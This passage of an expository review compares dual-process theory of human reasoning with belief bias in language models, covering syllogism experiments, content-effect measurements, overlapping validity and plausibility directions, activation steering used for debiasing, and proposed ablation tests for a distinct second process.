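- Type 2 processing depends on working memory and makes hypothetical thinking possible. It allows people to reason from a supposition without confusing it with what they believe.

Type 1 processing is usually fast, unconscious and associative, but Evans and Stanovich treat these features as typical rather than defining. They also reject the idea that Type 1 processing causes all errors and Type 2 processing always corrects them. Experts practise some skills until they become automatic, and careful deliberation can lead to a biased answer.

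In one version of the theory, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which Type 2 processing may replace. People are less likely to reconsider an answer that feels right, even on tasks where that feeling is unrelated to accuracy. In other versions, both types run in parallel and compete.

### Criticisms of the theory

In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, Keren and Schul (2009) question whether two-system theories are coherent and whether the evidence supports them. One of their objections is that the features attributed to each system don't reliably occur together. For example, fluent readers can't help recognising a word, which makes the process automatic, but they are fully aware of having read it.

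Evans and Stanovich reply that this objection defeats only theories in which every feature is essential. Their own theory needs just one feature that always separates the two types of processing. But *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argues that the theory they end up defending resembles the single-process account they oppose.

De Neys (2022) makes a different criticism in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, objecting to the common assumption that intuition cannot produce certain answers, such as the logically correct ones. In some experiments, people have to answer a problem almost immediately and can then answer again without time pressure. Those who finish with the correct answer often gave it the first time.

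The same assumption makes it hard to explain why people ever start deliberating. If intuition produced only one answer, people would have no conflict to notice until they had already deliberated. Many people probably sense the conflict intuitively. Evans and Stanovich cite brain-imaging studies that found signs that people detected a conflict when the logical answer differed from the one that fit their beliefs.

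### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The usual test is a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Whether the premises are actually true doesn't matter. Validity and plausibility can therefore occur in any combination:

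| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are retrievers. All retrievers are dogs. So all labradors are dogs. | All labradors are retrievers. All retrievers are cats. So all labradors are cats. |
| Invalid | All labradors are animals. All dogs are animals. So all labradors are dogs. | All labradors are animals. All cats are animals. So all labradors are cats. |

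The valid argument about cats and the invalid argument about dogs are conflict items, because belief favours one answer and logic the other.

In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge valid and invalid arguments, some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. People accepted 89% of the valid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it was unbelievable. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71% and 10%. Belief affected their answers, but so did logic, since they accepted more valid than invalid arguments whether or not the conclusion was believable.

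These figures alone don't show that people use two processes, because a single process that took both logic and belief into account could produce them. Evans and Stanovich rely more on experiments that interfere with deliberation by making people hurry or giving them something to remember at the same time. In these experiments, accuracy fell and belief bias grew. If the interference had just made the task harder, people would have guessed more, which would have weakened the effects of both logic and belief.

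### Belief bias in ten language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premises in classical logic. They combined each pair with ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines", and used each set once with a true conclusion and once with a false one. About 42% of the arguments were valid. They held back 30% of the syllogisms for testing. Each model had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after written reasoning.

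They measured the influence of plausibility with the content effect. If $A$ is accuracy on one of the four kinds of argument, then

$$\Delta_{\text{valid}} = A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{invalid}} = A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}}$$

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{valid}} + \Delta_{\text{invalid}}\right)$$

The content effect is 0 if plausibility makes no difference on average and 1 if it completely determines the answers. For Qwen2.5-32B without written reasoning, the two differences were 100 − 60.92 = 39.08 and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 percentage points. Their average is 34.81 points, so the content effect was 0.348. The same formula gives 0.47 for the people tested in 1983:

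| Accuracy | People | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 89% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 56% | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | 29% | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible | 90% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.47 | 0.348 | 0.096 |

Plausibility affected all ten models when they answered immediately, and written reasoning reduced the effect in nine of them:

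| Content effect | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The exception was Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest effect to begin with. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on judging syllogisms, cites earlier studies in which larger models made fewer mistakes but had the same biases as people.

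People and models differed in a way that the overall scores don't show. Belief affected people more on invalid arguments, where they mainly erred by accepting believable conclusions that didn't follow. In nine of the ten models, plausibility had a larger effect on valid arguments. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, accepted only 29% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions. The choice of arguments might explain this difference. The invalid arguments in the 1983 study closely resembled the valid ones, with the terms of the conclusion reversed. The 2025 set covered every pair of premises, so it probably included many invalid arguments that were easy to reject.

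Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the models' bias comes from their training data. Most valid arguments that people write have true premises, so models are trained on few valid arguments with false premises. If so, plausibility is a shortcut like word overlap. However, nobody has counted how many valid arguments in the training data have false premises.

### Overlapping directions for validity and plausibility

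To see how the models represent validity and plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues took activations at the last token before the answer. They computed a validity direction as the difference between the average activation for arguments that a model called valid and the average for those it called invalid. They computed a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged 1,056 individual statements true or false.

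Both directions controlled the answers. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the validity direction reversed nearly every judgment of validity, and the plausibility direction did the same for judgments of truth. The researchers then measured how closely the two directions aligned, using their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, p) = \frac{v \cdot p}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles. In the layers where steering worked well, the average similarity was 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, although the study elsewhere gives the lower end as 0.48. Vectors with a cosine of 0.6 overlap substantially but are far from identical, since only 36% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

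Two tasks with similar prompts and two possible answers might produce similar directions whatever they were about. As controls, the researchers found directions for whether a word names a broader or narrower category than another, using the same words as the syllogisms, and for whether a request is harmful. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so task format and vocabulary alone don't explain the overlap between validity and plausibility. But neither control task involves judging whether a claim is correct, so the shared part might represent something as general as agreement, which would favour "valid" in one task and "true" in the other.

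The overlap seems to matter for behaviour. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect, after controlling for written reasoning. Steering a model towards "this statement is true" can also make it call an argument valid. Steering each task with the other task's direction reversed more than 75% of the answers at one or more layers in nine of the ten models, and up to about 50% in Qwen3-4B.

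Cross-steering shows that plausibility can influence the judgment in this way, but not that it usually does. The steering vectors were strong enough to reverse answers the model would otherwise have given confidently, whereas the effect of a plausible conclusion is often too weak to change the answer.

The overlap also can't be the whole explanation, because the directions were about as similar with written reasoning as without it, yet the content effect was much smaller with reasoning. After reasoning, the activations for "valid" and "invalid" answers formed tighter groups further from the boundary between them. Perhaps plausibility still biases the model in the same way, but rarely enough to change a clearer judgment.

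### Removing the bias by steering

Bertolazzi and colleagues next tried to separate the two properties. They averaged a layer's activations over the whole validity task, $\mu_V$, and over the whole plausibility task, $\mu_P$, and added the scaled difference while the model judged arguments:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,(\mu_V - \mu_P)$$

At the best layer, this debiasing vector cut the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072. Accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the vector mostly spread the errors more evenly over the four kinds of argument. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The model's accuracy reportedly rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second figure is identical to its accuracy with written reasoning and may be a copying error.

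A model that guesses at random would have a content effect of 0, so a low content effect doesn't show that a model reasons well. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a combined score that multiplies accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between conflict items and the rest. If we substitute the content effect for that gap, debiasing raises Qwen2.5-32B's score from about 0.53 to 0.76, although its accuracy hardly rises. It is better to report accuracy and bias separately.

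Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used about 16,000 syllogisms and eight smaller models. They made their vector by subtracting the average activations behind wrong answers from those behind right ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best steering strength raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and cut the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 percentage points. They define the effect differently, so these figures aren't comparable with those above. In Gemma 2 9B, the content effect fell from 8.5 to 1.9 points, but accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 83.3%.

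A fixed vector didn't help Llama 3.2 3B at all. Pushing one way improved its accuracy on valid arguments and pushing the other way improved it on invalid ones, as if the vector mainly favoured one of the two answers. The researchers therefore chose the direction separately for each argument:

1. Record the activations for a new argument.
2. Find the training arguments with the most similar activations, and check whether most of them are valid.
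3. Steer one way if they are and the other way if they aren't.

Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points. The activations evidently contained information about validity that the model didn't fully use in its answers, much as probes could identify the larger of two numbers when the models could not. However, much of the improvement depends on the comparison with training arguments, which may simply match logical forms that appeared in training and push the model towards the right answer for each.

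Steering vectors made from syllogisms had mixed effects on other tasks. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B. If the vectors had strengthened a general ability to set belief aside, their effects should have transferred better.

### Evidence for the analogy

Early language models made some of the errors that psychologists associate with intuition. In one standard test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then $x + (x + 1) = 1.10$, so the ball costs 5 cents.

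In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, often gave the intuitive but wrong answer too. This result is now mostly of historical interest. The problem is so famous that a newer model could recall the correct answer, and an older one might have learned the typical mistake from texts about it.

The effects of written reasoning provide better evidence. People show less belief bias when they have time and attention to deliberate, and most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested showed less of it when they wrote out their reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) reports a similar result for confirmation bias, in which a model keeps an earlier conclusion despite new evidence against it. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, and extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

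Training to reason may also change how a model interprets the question. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) examined arguments for which everyday interpretation and formal logic lead to different answers. Non-reasoning models tended to favour the everyday interpretation, and reasoning models the formal one. Some of the apparent reduction in bias might therefore reflect a stricter reading of the question.

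### Where the analogy breaks down

A single forward pass can do more than associate, so a model's immediate answers can't simply be equated with Type 1 processing and its written reasoning with Type 2. Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing out the steps. Immediate answers also show some ability to reason from a false supposition, which Evans and Stanovich regard as central to Type 2 processing. When Qwen3-32B had to answer at once, it correctly accepted 90% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions. It may have recognised the form of the arguments, but it wasn't relying only on whether the conclusions were plausible.

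Written reasoning can rationalise an answer that the model had already reached, so its presence doesn't prove that the model deliberated. People defend their wrong choices in the card puzzle in much the same way.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories about what characters believe, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. On the hardest of three question sets, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 69.3% at the highest.

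The same study compared Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned on and off. The parameters are identical in both modes, so any difference comes from the text the model writes before answering. On the most complex stories, the model answered 58 questions correctly in both modes, another 49 only with reasoning on, and another 39 only with it off. Lucky guesses probably account for some of these, since the questions were multiple choice. Still, one network can succeed on different questions depending on whether it reasons in writing first, without a separate component for deliberation.

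Researchers do not even agree on how to apply the labels System 1 and System 2 to language models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls large language models System 2 machines because they produce text one token at a time. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, compare large language models to System 1 when reasoning is off and to System 2 when it is on. They call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning it describes how a model behaves, not how it computes its answers.

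Halimeh and colleagues had six models make 21,600 choices in a simulated online grocery store. Some versions of the store nudged them with a default option, which works on people mostly automatically. Others used social influence, which people tend to reflect on. More reasoning made the models less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to social influence. This fits dual-process theory's distinction between automatic and reflective influences, but it contradicts the popular idea that deliberation generally protects against bias. Reasoning weakened the effect of defaults mainly in each company's larger model and strengthened the effect of social influence mainly in its smaller one.

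People and models might also resemble each other because neither has two kinds of process. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people, like language models, act by completing patterns. In their account, the same basic operation produces both deliberate behaviour, which draws on rules that a person currently has in mind, and automatic behaviour, which draws on patterns that experience has built into long-term memory. This is a theory of human behaviour rather than a finding about the brain, and it has to explain the same experiments on time pressure and memory load as rival theories.

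### What a second process would look like

Researchers could look for a distinct second process in a model by adapting the experiments on people. Instead of giving a model something to remember, they could ablate groups of attention heads or neurons and see how its errors change. Suppose a model starts out like Qwen2.5-32B, with 99% accuracy when logic and plausibility agree and 64% when they conflict. The following figures are invented, but they show how different kinds of damage would appear:

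| What the ablation removed | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | 55% | 52% |
| Sensitivity to logic | 95% | 10% |
| Sensitivity to plausibility | 85% | 85% |

If one group of components affected only sensitivity to logic and another only sensitivity to plausibility, the two processes would be at least partly separate. This is possible even though the validity and plausibility directions overlap, because Bertolazzi and colleagues measured those directions just before the answer, where the outputs of separate processes could already have combined.

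Separate components for logic and plausibility would still not be enough to show two processes, because removing either term from a weighted sum of the two cues would also leave the other to determine the answer. In Evans and Stanovich's theory, the second process intervenes on a default answer. A model with such a process should first favour the plausible answer, and some later component should override that answer when it conflicts with logic. Ablating that component should restore the plausible answer on conflict items and leave other answers unchanged. *Signatures of human-like processing* found that models can favour a wrong answer partway through a forward pass, but one process gradually refining its answer could also produce a later change of preference.

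The override should also work outside syllogisms. The same component should help a model judge 6 kg of popcorn heavier than 4 kg of iron, or recommend driving to a car wash 50 metres away. If each task depended on a different component, the model would have learned several separate skills rather than a general process of deliberation.

Written reasoning needs its own test, because it gives the model extra forward passes, which could improve an answer without involving a second process. If writing does engage a second process, ablating some components should damage the logic of the model's written reasoning but not the logic of its immediate answers. If the same components matter equally for both, written reasoning is more likely to be the same process running repeatedly on a longer text.
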